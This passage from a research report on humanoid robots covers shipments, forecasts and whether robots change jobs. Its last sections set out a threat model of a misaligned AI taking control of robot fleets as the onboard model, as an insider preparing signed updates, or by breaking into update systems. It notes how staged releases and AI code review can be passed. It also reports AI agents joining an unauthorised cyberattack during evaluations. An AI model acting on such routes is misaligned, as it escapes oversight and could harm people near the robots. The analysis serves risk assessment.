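UBTECH's results show the same trend. The company is known for industrial robots, and its customers are mostly car and electronics makers. Its market share rose from 4.4% (about 1,000 robots) in the first half of the year to 19.8% (about 3,200 robots) in the third quarter, helped by a new line of lifelike humanoids for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. Buyers value these robots for their human appearance and conversation, so the increase is weak evidence of demand for robots that can do many kinds of physical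 work.

### Who buys from Unitree and AgiBot

Unitree's listing documents show what its customers use humanoids for. Research and education brought in 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue, and industrial applications about 9%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Reception and tour-guide work for companies made up roughly 50% to 70% of the industrial part, and the rest included manufacturing and inspection, according to the prospectus as quoted by Live in the Future.

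On these numbers, factory work and inspection account for at most 3% to 5% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. If those customers paid average prices, they bought at most about 150 to 250 of the 5,500 robots the company says it shipped in 2025. The number could be lower if industrial buyers chose more expensive models.

A laboratory may give the same research robot a new task every week, so a Unitree robot at a university probably changes tasks more often than any humanoid in a factory. But the university's staff retask it themselves, and nobody depends on the result. Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?* reports that Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that customers largely supply the robots' intelligence themselves. The article adds that people often teleoperate the robots in Unitree's videos.

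AgiBot has a wider range of customers. It sells several versions of its small X2, for entertainment, guiding visitors, teaching and research, and data production. Many X2s in China belong to rental companies that hire them out for performances. A rented robot may go to a different customer every few days, but it still does the same kind of work.

Another AgiBot model, the G2, does most of the company's factory work. Groups of G2s work on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car components. Their tasks include loading and unloading machines and assembling parts. Counterpoint Research and ITHome both describe these deployments, but neither says how many robots there are or whether the same robot does more than one of the tasks.

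AgiBot offers its robots in packages for particular uses, and announced seven of these in April 2026. This makes sense because factories want a machine that does a known job. But much of the range of uses comes from different models and packages, so the company's sales don't show that one robot can move easily between uses.

### One robot, one job

The best-known Western deployment was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, where Figure's second robot, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure says the robot worked about 1,250 hours over ten months and loaded about 90,000 parts, an average of 72 an hour.

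A full-time worker puts in more hours than that in ten months, so even if a single robot did all the work, it didn't replace a whole job. Still, loading 90,000 parts goes far beyond a demonstration and shows that a humanoid can repeat a factory task for months. The robot did the same task throughout and didn't have to learn another, so the BMW deployment provides no evidence about retasking.

Its successor, Figure 03, has done more varied work, but not for a paying factory. In Figure's home trial, the same body did three chores using a different set of weights for each, which is closer to retasking. But the households were hosting an experiment and were not customers who relied on the robot.

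Toyota's seven Digits in Canada also have a single job, moving bins of parts in an area away from people. A bin has the same shape whatever is inside it, so the robots can handle many different car parts without learning a new movement. This makes the job useful and fairly easy to extend, for example to bins from another supplier. It also makes the robots' limits easy to miss, because a Digit that can carry a bin of bolts may be unable to pick up one bolt.

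NEO, the home robot from 1X, is meant to do many different chores in the same house. It would be the most interesting of these robots for retasking if it always chose its own movements, but a remote expert can help with unfamiliar chores. If NEO tidies the living room by itself and the expert then steers it through the dishes, its policy has controlled it for only one of the two chores.

There can't be many NEOs at work yet. Leju, the fifth-largest maker in Counterpoint's ranking for the first half of 2026, shipped 650 humanoids, so 1X must have shipped fewer. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years.

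Galbot, a Chinese company that shipped over 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, has placed its robots in shops. Its pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has gone from a trial to daily operation, and it is also opening small unstaffed shops called Galaxy Space Capsule. ITHome notes that a shop is a demanding place for a first deployment because the goods keep changing and the robot has to work around the clock.

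A pharmacy robot therefore handles new objects all the time, but its job is always to find an item, pick it up and hand it over. Galbot has developed separate VLA models for factories. It also tested its robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL, which Counterpoint takes as a sign that they can adapt quickly to completely new surroundings. The test put the robots in a new place, and perhaps gave them a new task, but Counterpoint doesn't say how much preparation was needed or how well the robots did.

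### Agreements for later

Several of the largest numbers in the news refer to robots that don't exist yet. GXO, an American logistics company, and Apptronik, which makes a humanoid called Apollo, announced plans in November 2026 to put up to 1,000 Apollos into warehouses over four years. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the companies will begin trials in 2027 and expect the first deployment, in North America, late that year. They will go further only if the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations.

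GXO and Apptronik have worked together since 2024, so the first robot in this plan will start regular work about three years into their partnership. The many possible jobs include picking goods from shelves, moving cases and bins, packing and sorting.

The companies plan to assess these uses one at a time. This cautious approach suggests that they don't expect an Apollo that has learned to move bins to be ready for packing too. If the plan succeeds, though, GXO could become one of the first customers to have the same humanoids do several real jobs, because the jobs are in the same kind of building and the agreement covers them all.

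The robot company Humanoid has a similar agreement with Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and other machine parts, for 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032. Schaeffler's factories have plenty of handling and machine-loading work. But the range is so wide and the date so far off that the agreement is more a statement of intent than an order.

The GXO and Schaeffler agreements together cover 2,000 to 3,000 robots if everything goes to plan. Counterpoint's shares imply that makers shipped about 2,900 humanoids for manufacturing in the first half of 2026, so even complete success would add little to the world total. The agreements would matter more as evidence that established companies found the robots worth keeping after thorough trials.

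Tesla's Optimus also belongs with the plans for now, since Tesla is keeping this year's robots for itself.

### How many have changed jobs

In the documented cases, no customer has moved a humanoid from one real job to a different one. ZhaoFeng comes closest. Its Leju robots handle different parts at different workstations, but all of them load machines. Figure switched one robot from parcels to towels, but only to demonstrate its own technology.

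Some customers may have moved robots between jobs without any public record. A Chinese electronics factory, for example, could easily have shifted a few G2s from loading to assembly. But makers have a strong commercial reason to publicise such moves, because the ability to change jobs is their robots' main advantage over cheaper machines. If it happened often, a maker would probably have published the details by now.

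Far more robots could be moved in principle. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, 18% of humanoids went to factories and warehouses and 19% to service and guidance. If those shares applied to all 54,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025, there would be about 10,000 robots in each category. The factory and warehouse estimate is probably too high, because the industrial share was smaller in 2025 and many of those robots are still in trials.

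An owner could load new software onto most of these machines, but they might not then do the new job acceptably. A factory robot already has arms and grippers suited to handling goods, so a similar job nearby might need only some demonstrations and a few weeks of testing. A receptionist robot may have hands that can wave and point but can't lift a box. The remaining 34,000 perform, serve researchers or record data, and there is even less evidence about how well they would do other work. Many are small, and the most common research model, Unitree's G1, completed none of its household tasks in RoboColosseum.

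Makers shipped roughly 4,000 humanoids for manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026. That is equal to a little more than 1% of the ordinary industrial robots that factories install every six months, which number about 300,000.

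## How credible are the forecasts of mass deployment?

Forecasts of half a million or more humanoids a year by 2030 are plausible but very uncertain. Sales could reach that level even if they grew much more slowly than they have since 2025. But some forecasters have doubled or quadrupled their forecasts from one edition to the next. Tesla's targets deserve less trust, because the company has missed several earlier ones. Nearly all of these forecasts count robots shipped, so they could come true even if giving a robot a new job stayed slow and expensive.

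### Who expects how many

Smart Analytics Global expects makers to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to GDN Online. Deutsche Bank expects nearly 50,000 in 2026 and about 700,500 in 2030, according to Wallstreetcn's *德银大幅上调人形机器人出货预测* (2026). Bank of America forecasts more, 90,000 and 1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts for China alone, and its latest numbers are 50,000 and 446,000, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030*.

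Omdia thinks annual shipments of humanoid robots could pass a million by the early 2030s, according to Chan's *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (2026). Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein expected shipments to pass a million between 2030 and 2032, according to *Humanoid robot industry* (2025), which calls their forecasts "bold yet educated guesses". The research firm IDTechEx expects shipments to approach 1.8 million only in 2036, but its forecast covers just car making, logistics and homes, according to Malinga's *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality* (2026). Another research firm, Berg Insight, expects annual shipments of 26 million in 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026).

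1X aims to build more than 100,000 humanoid robots a year by 2027, and Tesla aims to build 20,000 a week.

| Forecaster | Business | Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Later shipments | Growth a year, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | market research | second half of 2026 | about 60,000 | 500,000 in 2030 | 70% |
| Deutsche Bank | banking | June 2026 | nearly 50,000 | 700,500 in 2030 | 93% |
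| Bank of America | banking | by March 2026 | 90,000 | 1.2 million in 2030 | 91% |
| Morgan Stanley (China only) | banking | mid-2026 | about 50,000 | 446,000 in 2030 | 73% |
| Omdia | market research | by June 2026 | no figure | over 1 million a year by the early 2030s | – |
| IDTechEx | market research | by May 2026 | no figure | nearly 1.8 million in 2036 | – |
| Berg Insight | market research | September 2026 | no figure | 26 million in 2040 | – |
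| 1X (own output) | makes humanoids | undated | no figure | over 100,000 a year by 2027 | – |
| Tesla (own output) | makes humanoids | October 2026 | no figure | 20,000 a week, at least a year away | – |

Every forecaster in the table has some interest in a large market. Research firms sell reports to companies that want to enter it. Banks earn money when clients trade shares and when companies list on a stock exchange. At least 50 AI and robotics companies plan to list in China and Hong Kong by the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘How many will survive?’*. Goldman Sachs' humanoid report (2024) carries a notice that the bank may have a conflict of interest, though such notices are standard in bank research and a forecast can be right even if the forecaster has an interest in it.

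People with less to gain have mostly avoided numbers. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Chan that humanoids are expensive and fragile and depend on highly structured surroundings. The Mercator Institute for China Studies considers even Chinese models "far too expensive for widespread deployment". Rodney Brooks does give dates, but they are more about dexterity than sales. He also sells rival robots.

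### How fast sales would have to grow

The last column of the table comes from the formula for average growth over four years,

$$g = \left(\frac{S_{2030}}{S_{2026}}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

where $S$ is the number of robots shipped in a year. For Smart Analytics Global, 500,000 divided by 60,000 is 8.33, and the fourth root of 8.33 is 1.70, so shipments would have to grow by 70% a year. Fortune gives Bank of America's growth rate as 86%, but the bank's own start and end figures imply 91%.

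Growth so far has been much faster. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 shipments in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 a year later, nearly four times as many. IDC's count rose by 432%, according to Koetsier. But such fast growth is easy only from a very small base. If sales quadrupled every year from 60,000 in 2026, makers would ship 15 million robots in 2030, which no forecaster in the table expects.

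Growth has to slow, and the number of shipments in 2030 depends heavily on how quickly it does. From a base of 60,000 shipments, growth of 40% a year would lead to about 230,000 in 2030, while growth of 100% a year would lead to 960,000.

At similar sales volumes, electric cars grew about as fast as Bank of America expects humanoid robots to grow. By the International Energy Agency's counts, electric car sales rose from roughly 45,000 in 2011 to 550,000 in 2015, or 87% a year. From 2012 to 2016, the rate was about 61%. Whether the forecast is steeper than the early electric car market, as Fortune describes it, therefore depends on the starting year.

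The electric car is an encouraging but limited precedent for makers of humanoids. People who bought electric cars in 2011 already knew how they would use one, while a factory that buys a humanoid still has to find out which jobs it can do and whether the work justifies the price.

Industrial robots have grown far more slowly. The number in use doubled in about seven years, or roughly 10% a year, and factories now install a little over 600,000 annually, more than six decades after General Motors installed the first one. Deutsche Bank expects yearly humanoid shipments to pass that number within four years. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that clean floors or carry goods, were about 199,000 in 2024, according to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*. Even Smart Analytics Global's forecast for humanoids in 2030 is two and a half times that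 number.

If annual shipments grow steadily between 2026 and 2030, makers would ship about 1.1 million humanoids over the five years under Smart Analytics Global's forecast, 1.4 million under Deutsche Bank's and 2.4 million under Bank of America's. The fleet at the end of 2030 would be smaller than these totals because some robots would have worn out. Even if every robot lasted only two years, about 800,000 of the 1.1 million in Smart Analytics Global's forecast would remain, because shipments would grow so fast that most of the robots would be less than two years old.

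Forecasts for 2050 are too uncertain to be very useful. Wallstreetcn reports that Deutsche Bank forecasts 7 million shipments a year, while other accounts of the same forecast give 70 million. UBS expects demand of more than 86 million a year by 2050, according to Yicai Global's *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says*.

### Tesla's record

At the start of 2025, Elon Musk expected Tesla to build several thousand Optimus robots that year. Research firms' estimates for Tesla range from 150 to 800, far below his forecast.

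The hands of Tesla's Optimus robot were one of the main problems. In September 2025, Tesla was still struggling to make them nimble enough to thread a needle, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk gives update on Tesla Optimus progress*. That month, Musk said Optimus would eventually make up about 80% of Tesla's value.

Musk then promised a production-ready prototype in the first quarter of 2026, probably in February or March, according to Halk TV's *Musk robot ordusu hazırlıyor*. He also spoke of a later version that Tesla might build at 50 to 100 million a year. By late October, Tesla still hadn't shown the newest robot in public, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*.

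Tesla has met one of its production dates. *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors*, as reposted in February 2026 by From the Trenches World Report, mentions Tesla's plan to start an Optimus production line at the end of the year. Tesla cleared its old car lines at Fremont in 46 days and had started production by October. The company called the robots "the first production-quality bots we've built" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reproduces.

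Only Tesla has judged their quality so far, and it hasn't said how many it has made. Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, which reviews the company's documents one by one, found no production figure or price.

On the October earnings call, Musk said it would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer" to reach 20,000 robots a week, Asianet Newsable reports. ETV Bharat gives the target as the end of 2027, which is more definite than Musk's estimate. Musk expects growth to follow an S-curve, with a slow and bumpy start.

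At Musk's target rate of 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would need less than three weeks to match the roughly 54,000 humanoids that all makers shipped from the start of 2025 to September 2026. It would build 1.04 million in a year, well above Deutsche Bank's forecast for the whole world in 2030. Either Tesla will take much longer than Musk suggests or the bank's forecast is far too low. Deutsche Bank separately estimates that Tesla will sell 200,000 Optimus robots in 2035, according to Wccftech, which is ten weeks of production at Musk's target rate.

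The Model 3 is a useful comparison for Optimus because it was also a new Tesla product with an ambitious schedule. Tesla began making the car in July 2017 and planned to reach 5,000 a week by the end of that year, but took until the middle of 2018, about six months late. Musk wants to make Optimus at four times that rate. The Model 3 could also use the car industry's existing suppliers, but Musk has said that humanoids have no supply chain.

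In January, Musk told the World Economic Forum that Tesla would probably be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027, according to TechCentral's *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming*. He now expects the first deliveries around the same time, but to companies, which would use the robots for dangerous or repetitive work.

### Analysts who expected too few

Bank analysts, by contrast, have mostly forecast too few shipments for 2026. In 2025, Deutsche Bank forecast 17,500 for 2026, but makers passed that number in the first half of the year by every research firm's count. In February, UBS forecast 30,000 for the year, with 40,000 in its most optimistic case, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026).

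The table compares the forecasts with Counterpoint's count of just over 38,000 shipments by the end of September.

| Forecast for 2026 | Made | Number | Still needed from October to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank, old | 2025 | 17,500 | already passed |
| UBS | February 2026 | 30,000 | already passed |
| Deutsche Bank, new | June 2026 | nearly 50,000 | about 12,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | second half of 2026 | about 60,000 | about 22,000 |
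| Bank of America | by March 2026 | 90,000 | about 52,000 |

Makers shipped over 16,000 robots in the third quarter, so Deutsche Bank's new forecast looks safe and Smart Analytics Global's looks possible. Smart Analytics Global's forecast is harder to reach by its own count, which is lower than Counterpoint's, because second-half sales would have to be more than double first-half sales. Bank of America's forecast will probably prove too high, since fourth-quarter shipments would need to be more than three times those in the third.

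Morgan Stanley's forecast for China shows how much a forecast can change in a year. In January the bank expected 14,000 shipments in 2026, but it later raised this to 28,000 and then to 50,000. The last figure may well be close, but by then the bank could see how the year was going.

Bank of America's estimate of 18,000 humanoids in use in 2025, quoted in EY's *Why it's time to get ready for humanoid robots* (2025), matches IDC's count of shipments. But EY published it in November, when most of the year was over. The match also depends on which robots are counted. The International Federation of Robotics found that companies sold only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, TechCentral.ie reports, but that figure excludes consumer and military robots.

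The Chinese government seems to have been too optimistic. Gan Xiaobin of the industry ministry said China expected to build over 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Geekweek's *Rekord sprzedaży humanoidalnych maszyn. Roboty na każdą kieszeń*. Factories can build robots without shipping them, but a gap of that size between production and shipments would leave tens of thousands in storage.

So far, Tesla and a government that promotes the industry have forecast too many robots, while most of the banks have forecast too few. The banks' misses may be due less to factories than to the theme parks, shops and receptions behind much of the recent growth. Deutsche Bank attributes its higher forecast to lower prices, aggressive selling and Chinese makers expanding with money from stock-market listings, none of which requires the robots to have become much more capable.

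Longer-term forecasts are harder to check, but their revisions give some idea of how uncertain they are. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast 1.4 million shipments in 2035, four times its forecast from a year earlier. TechCentral calculates that Grand View Research's newest report implies a market of about $15.3 billion in 2030, almost four times the figure in the previous edition. Some of that increase comes from different methods.

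Grand View Research has also changed its view of what the robots are for. In its earlier edition, most of the robots were wheeled and the largest use was personal assistance and caregiving, while in the new one most are legged and the largest use is manufacturing. The earlier edition also listed Willow Garage, a robotics laboratory that closed in 2014, among the important companies.

### What could limit production

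Tesla and the Chinese makers face different limits. Tesla says most of the equipment to build a million robots a year is in place at Fremont, but it still has to debug about 10,000 components and production parts, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). In a new product, one faulty or missing part can stop the production line.

Tesla says the hands are the hardest part of Optimus to design. A manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by fitting simple grippers, so shipments could grow quickly without the robots becoming easier to give new work.

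Actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, are a further difficulty. Each is usually a motor with gears and sensors. If a robot has 30 powered joints, a factory that builds a million robots a year needs 30 million actuators, each able to survive constant use. Tesla certified three suppliers, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, for mass production of Optimus components in September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

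Compact, powerful motors usually contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, and most of those magnets come from China. Restrictions on Chinese exports are among Tesla's unsolved problems. These restrictions hurt foreign makers more than Chinese ones, so they might determine who builds the robots without greatly reducing the total number built.

Reliability limits sales as well as production. Musk doesn't expect Tesla to solve its remaining problems with reliability and service life until around the end of 2027. A robot that often breaks down is expensive even if its purchase price is low, because the owner pays for repairs and for someone to do the work in the meantime.

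Many Chinese makers can already build more robots than they sell. Matrix Robotics, a start-up in Shanghai, told Chan in June that it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026. It had about 1,000 orders and had made only a few hundred robots. UBTECH planned capacity for 10,000 robots this year but had shipped only about 4,200 by the end of September, judging by Counterpoint's market shares. Chibo Tang, who invests in robotics companies at Gobi Partners, thinks makers can't really start mass production until buyers have more uses for the robots.

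### What could limit demand

Cheaper robots should attract more buyers. The parts for a Chinese humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects that cost to fall below $17,000 by 2030. IDTechEx expects average selling prices to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 in 2030. It thinks the robots could then cost less than $5 an hour to run in busy factories.

Morgan Stanley's forecast seems to depend less on falling prices. The bank values the Chinese market at about $2 billion in 2026 and $15 billion in 2030. Dividing these values by its shipment forecasts gives about $40,000 per robot in 2026 and $34,000 in 2030. If the values consist mostly of robot sales, the bank expects unit sales to grow nearly ninefold while prices fall by only about 16%. Buyers would therefore have to find many more uses for the robots, or governments would have to buy more of them.

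IDTechEx also warns that low cost isn't a sufficient reason to buy. A humanoid that stands idle between deliveries costs its owner almost as much as one that works all day, so the cost of an hour's useful work depends heavily on how much of the day the robot is in use.

The Chinese state is already an important customer. Orders placed in 2025 were worth over 2 billion yuan, and many came from state-owned companies that wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment, according to Morgan Stanley. In 2026 State Grid, the state electricity company, placed an order worth 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion), The Business Times reports. That order also covers two-armed and other kinds of robot, so we can't tell how many humanoids it includes.

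Local governments also support robot companies with cheap or free land and offices, so shipments depend less on whether the robots pay for themselves. This support could help the industry survive until its products improve, but sales could fall quickly if officials changed their priorities.

Chinese officials have worried about a bubble for about a year. In November 2025, Li Chao, spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said the industry had to balance fast growth against the risk of a bubble. More than 150 companies were making humanoids, and TecnoAndroid's *Cina, la corsa ai robot umanoidi rischia di trasformarsi in una bolla* reports that she was concerned about how similar many of the robots were. According to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides*, she warned that too many near-identical models could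 leave less room for research.

On 28 August 2026, Li repeated the warning, telling the industry to avoid blind imitation and a "herd-like rush", according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). But at the same press conference she promised more training data, more places to test robots and support for companies that develop the models. On 9 October, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published guidelines against blind investment in new technology generally. The government wants the industry to grow with less waste, so these statements aren't evidence that it plans to withdraw support.

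Investors have become more cautious too. Unitree's shares rose sharply when it listed in Shanghai in August, but by September they had fallen more than 50% from their peak. The company was still selling thousands of robots, so the fall reflects investors' lower expectations more than weak current demand.

Investment far exceeds sales. Chinese companies in the field raised about $13 billion in the first half of 2026, more than six times what Morgan Stanley expects the country's humanoid market to be worth in the whole year. Part of that money probably returns to the industry as orders, because companies buy humanoids to record training data for their models. Those orders would fall if investment fell. Theme parks and factories that find the robots useful would have less reason to stop buying.

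A collapse wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts for 2030 wrong. AgiBot and Unitree already ship most of the world's humanoids, so dozens of small makers could close with little effect on total shipments. But a long fall in investment would slow research on reliability and robotic hands, and the forecasts depend on progress in both.

### More robots, not necessarily more kinds of work

UBS was wrong about the number of robots in 2026 but seems to have been right about their abilities. Its analyst Phyllis Wang expected only a small proportion to complete simple tasks autonomously outside entertainment and robot training, however many the makers produced. This fits Counterpoint's finding that only 18% of shipments in the first half of the year went to factories and warehouses. TechCentral.ie reports that carmakers usually test a few humanoids at a time, and sometimes dozens.

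If that share stayed at 18%, about 90,000 of the half a million shipments that Smart Analytics Global forecasts for 2030 would go to factories and warehouses. At 50%, the number would be 250,000. The share could therefore affect that number as much as the differences between firms' forecasts do.

Forecasts also count half-size robots, such as Unitree's G1, the same as full-size ones. Half-size models could make up about 70% of Chinese shipments this year, according to Morgan Stanley.

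Even Tesla's first large batches of robots won't go straight to work. Teslarati reports that the company plans an Optimus Academy, where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise many tasks and supply training data. This could make later robots easier to retask, but until then Tesla could build thousands of robots that do no regular work for customers.

Buyers may not need a robot that can change jobs. IDTechEx expects car factories to lead demand because their work is standardised and has clear boundaries between tasks. A maker could sell many humanoids there by teaching each one a single job well. Morgan Stanley forecasts more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050, and its *Humanoids* expects about 930 million of them to do repetitive, simple and structured work. Only 80 million would be in homes, where the work is most varied.

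## Who can send new instructions to a whole fleet?

A robot's maker can usually reach the most robots, because it supplies the software for every robot it has sold. An operator can redirect the robots at its own sites, while a remote helper or a person nearby can usually redirect only one at a time. An AI system would therefore reach the most robots if it were working inside a robot maker.

### From the maker to the machine

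Suppose a warehouse has twenty humanoids that carry bins, and someone wants them to stack boxes instead. The new instructions could come from the company that trains the model, the worker beside the robot, or several points in between.

| Link | Who controls it | Robots it can reach | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | the maker or a separate model developer | every robot that installs the model | the robot keeps its old model |
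| Software updates | the maker | every connected robot of that type | the robot keeps its old software |
| Fleet manager | the operator, often through the maker's cloud service | all the operator's robots on that system | the robot gets no new jobs |
| Remote helper | the maker's staff or the owner | one robot per helper | remote control ends |
| The robot's own computer | whoever can install software on it | one robot | the robot can keep working if its model is onboard |
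| Person beside the robot | staff or members of the household | one or a few robots | nothing changes |

Figure trains its own models, while Physical Intelligence and Nvidia train models for other companies' robots. A model used by several makers could give all their robots the same fault or hidden behaviour. But training a new version doesn't change robots already at work until somebody installs the new weights. Nvidia plans to release the weights for GR00T 2, and it won't be able to change the copies that companies download.

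Makers can deliver new software over the internet. 1X's NEO receives updates over Wi-Fi or 5G, according to *1X's NEO home robot launches*. 1X (2026) reports that it sold its first year's production of more than 10,000 NEOs in five days. Once it has delivered them, it could send one update to them all without a technician visiting any homes.

A fleet manager is software that an operator uses to assign work to its robots and monitor them. Operators of Agility's Digit robots use Arc to map the building, define the robots' workflow and run them from day to day, according to DC Velocity's *Agility's humanoid Digit robots strut into the Modex show*. Agility Robotics describes Arc as a cloud platform with continuous software releases and standard connections to the customer's warehouse systems. An order to a Digit may therefore start in ordinary warehouse software, and whoever controls that software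 could send the robots to different bins without changing their policy.

The robots might lack the skill to stack boxes. Arc also delivers new skills over the air, according to Sacra's *Arc as Automation Integration Layer*, an investment analysis. If that is right, the same system can give a Digit the skill for a job and then assign it the job. If the warehouse lost its connection to Arc, a Digit might finish moving its current bin, but nobody could use Arc to give it another job.

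NEO's remote helpers are 1X employees in the United States who steer the robot with virtual-reality headsets, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The owner must let the helper into each scheduled session by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control, and the owner can mark rooms the robot must not enter. 1X also advertises that owners can steer NEO remotely themselves. Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need teleoperation, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

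Remote control can direct only a few robots at once because each needs a person to steer it. An AI that could steer robots well would remove that limit, though the language models in RoboColosseum were still slow and rarely succeeded. 1X's consent rule would still be an obstacle to an AI that gained access to the remote-control link. But if the robot's software enforces the rule, anyone who can replace that software can remove the rule.

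A person in the room can give NEO a chore by voice and can usually switch a robot off. In an unstaffed shop like the ones Galbot is opening, nobody is there to switch it off. A low battery won't reliably stop NEO either, because it plugs itself in when it needs a charge.

### Models on the robot and models on a server

Figure says its Helix model runs entirely on two graphics processors inside the robot. Redwood, the model that controls NEO's movements, also runs onboard. Each new NEO has a faster computer, Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which 1X says handles perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions without heavy use of the cloud. Figure's robots and NEO should therefore be able to keep doing familiar work when their internet connection fails.

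NEO may not do everything onboard, though. OODAloop's *1X's NEO humanoid gains autonomy with new Redwood AI model* reports that Redwood works with a language model outside the robot for voice control. Whoever controlled that language model could perhaps turn a request to water the plants into a different instruction without changing Redwood. Redwood would then carry out the wrong chore, but only one it had already learned. 1X may have moved some of the language model's work onto the newer computer.

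A robot whose movements come from a server would stop if it lost its connection, unless it had a simpler program to fall back on. This is inconvenient in a warehouse with poor radio coverage, but it gives the operator an easy way to halt the robots. Disconnecting a robot with an onboard model prevents further updates and remote orders, but it may not stop a harmful policy already installed on the robot.

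The company that runs a remote model can change it for every customer at once. No file on the robot changes, so a customer might not notice. With an onboard model, the robot has to install an update, and a careful operator can delay the update, record it and test it on one robot. A robot that runs its model onboard but installs every update automatically loses most of this advantage.

### Why control is more concentrated than in factories

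Factory robots come from many suppliers. Two factories with the same model of arm may use programs written by different engineers, and many robot cells run without an outside connection. Someone who wanted to redirect them all would have to deal with many separate systems, and then with the tools and fences. The large arm makers have sold far more robots than any humanoid company, but they can't necessarily send those robots new work.

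AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three quarters of the humanoids in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. Their robots are computers with network connections from the start. The number of robots that an update reaches is roughly

$$R = N \times c \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of robots the maker has sold, $c$ is the share that can connect to its servers, and $a$ is the share of those that install the update. If 60% of AgiBot's 20,000 humanoids were connected and 80% of those installed an update, it would reach 9,600 robots. If half the owners of the connected robots then blocked outside connections, it would reach 4,800. The percentages are invented, but they show that a maker's sales can greatly overstate its reach.

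Being able to send a robot an update also doesn't guarantee control over its work. Unitree's research customers largely supply their own software, so a new policy from Unitree might not run on their robots unless the update also replaced that software. A theme park that uses AgiBot's standard software has less software of its own that an update would need to replace.

Conventional equipment is also becoming easier to reach remotely, so the difference in connectivity between it and humanoids may shrink. JLG, an American maker of lifts, has added digital access control and over-the-air software updates to its connected machines, according to Construction Equipment's *JLG Adds Cloud Features to ClearSky* (2025). An update might stop a lift from working, but it can't make the lift do a warehouse worker's job.

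### What can stop a bad update

A maker can digitally sign each update file with a secret key, and its robots then refuse to install a file if the signature doesn't match. This protects the fleet from someone who alters an update on its way to the robots, but not from a person or program that controls the key or gets harmful code into the update before the company signs it.

Staged releases also limit the damage, because the maker sends an update to a few robots first and watches them before it continues. In the AgiBot example, a first stage of 1% would include only 96 robots. The maker would probably find out within hours if the new policy dropped boxes, but a policy that behaved normally until it received a particular instruction could pass every stage.

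Customers can protect themselves by keeping robots on a network with no outside connection and installing updates only after testing them, but they then get security fixes later and have no remote help. A factory with its own technical staff may accept those drawbacks. A household that bought NEO partly for its remote helpers has much less reason to, even though SMARTmania reports that the robot is supposed to work without sharing data with 1X.

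A mixed fleet is also harder to redirect. Someone who wanted to use robots from five makers might have to get into five companies and have a working policy for each body. Operators have a reason besides security to run different models, because no model in RoboColosseum was best on every robot. If many makers adopted the same remotely served model, though, buying robots from several of them would give much less protection.

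### Three positions for an AI

A misaligned AI could be the model that controls the robot. It wouldn't have to break into anything, because the operator would have installed it. A VLA like Helix seems unlikely to come up with elaborate plans. A general language model that plans the robot's work is a more serious concern, because it can reason about goals that take many steps, and one system on a company's servers could direct many robots.

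Robots running identical copies of a model don't automatically cooperate. Figure had two robots running the same Helix weights put away groceries together, but people told them what to do, such as handing over a bag of cookies. Copies of an onboard model would need a way to communicate before they could divide up a large job by themselves.

An AI could instead work inside the maker or the operator, for example by writing robot software, managing a fleet or helping to configure robots, as AI tools already do at Agility. If the company let it prepare updates, its instructions could reach the robots through the normal channel with a valid signature. An AI inside an operator would reach fewer robots, but it could start by assigning them work they already do, which would attract less attention than a new policy.

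This insider position gives the AI the widest reach, but it also subjects the AI to the company's checks. Engineers may review its code, and several people may have to approve an update before it is released. These checks would be weaker if the company also relied on AI systems to review the code, especially copies of the model that wrote it.

An AI could also break in from outside. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on the software company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, as the research organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

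An outside attacker who exploits a weakness in one robot may gain control of only that robot, but access to the maker's update system could give them control of the fleet. They would still need a policy for the new job. If the robots already had the necessary skills, a false order sent through a fleet manager might be enough.

### Weaknesses in commercial robots

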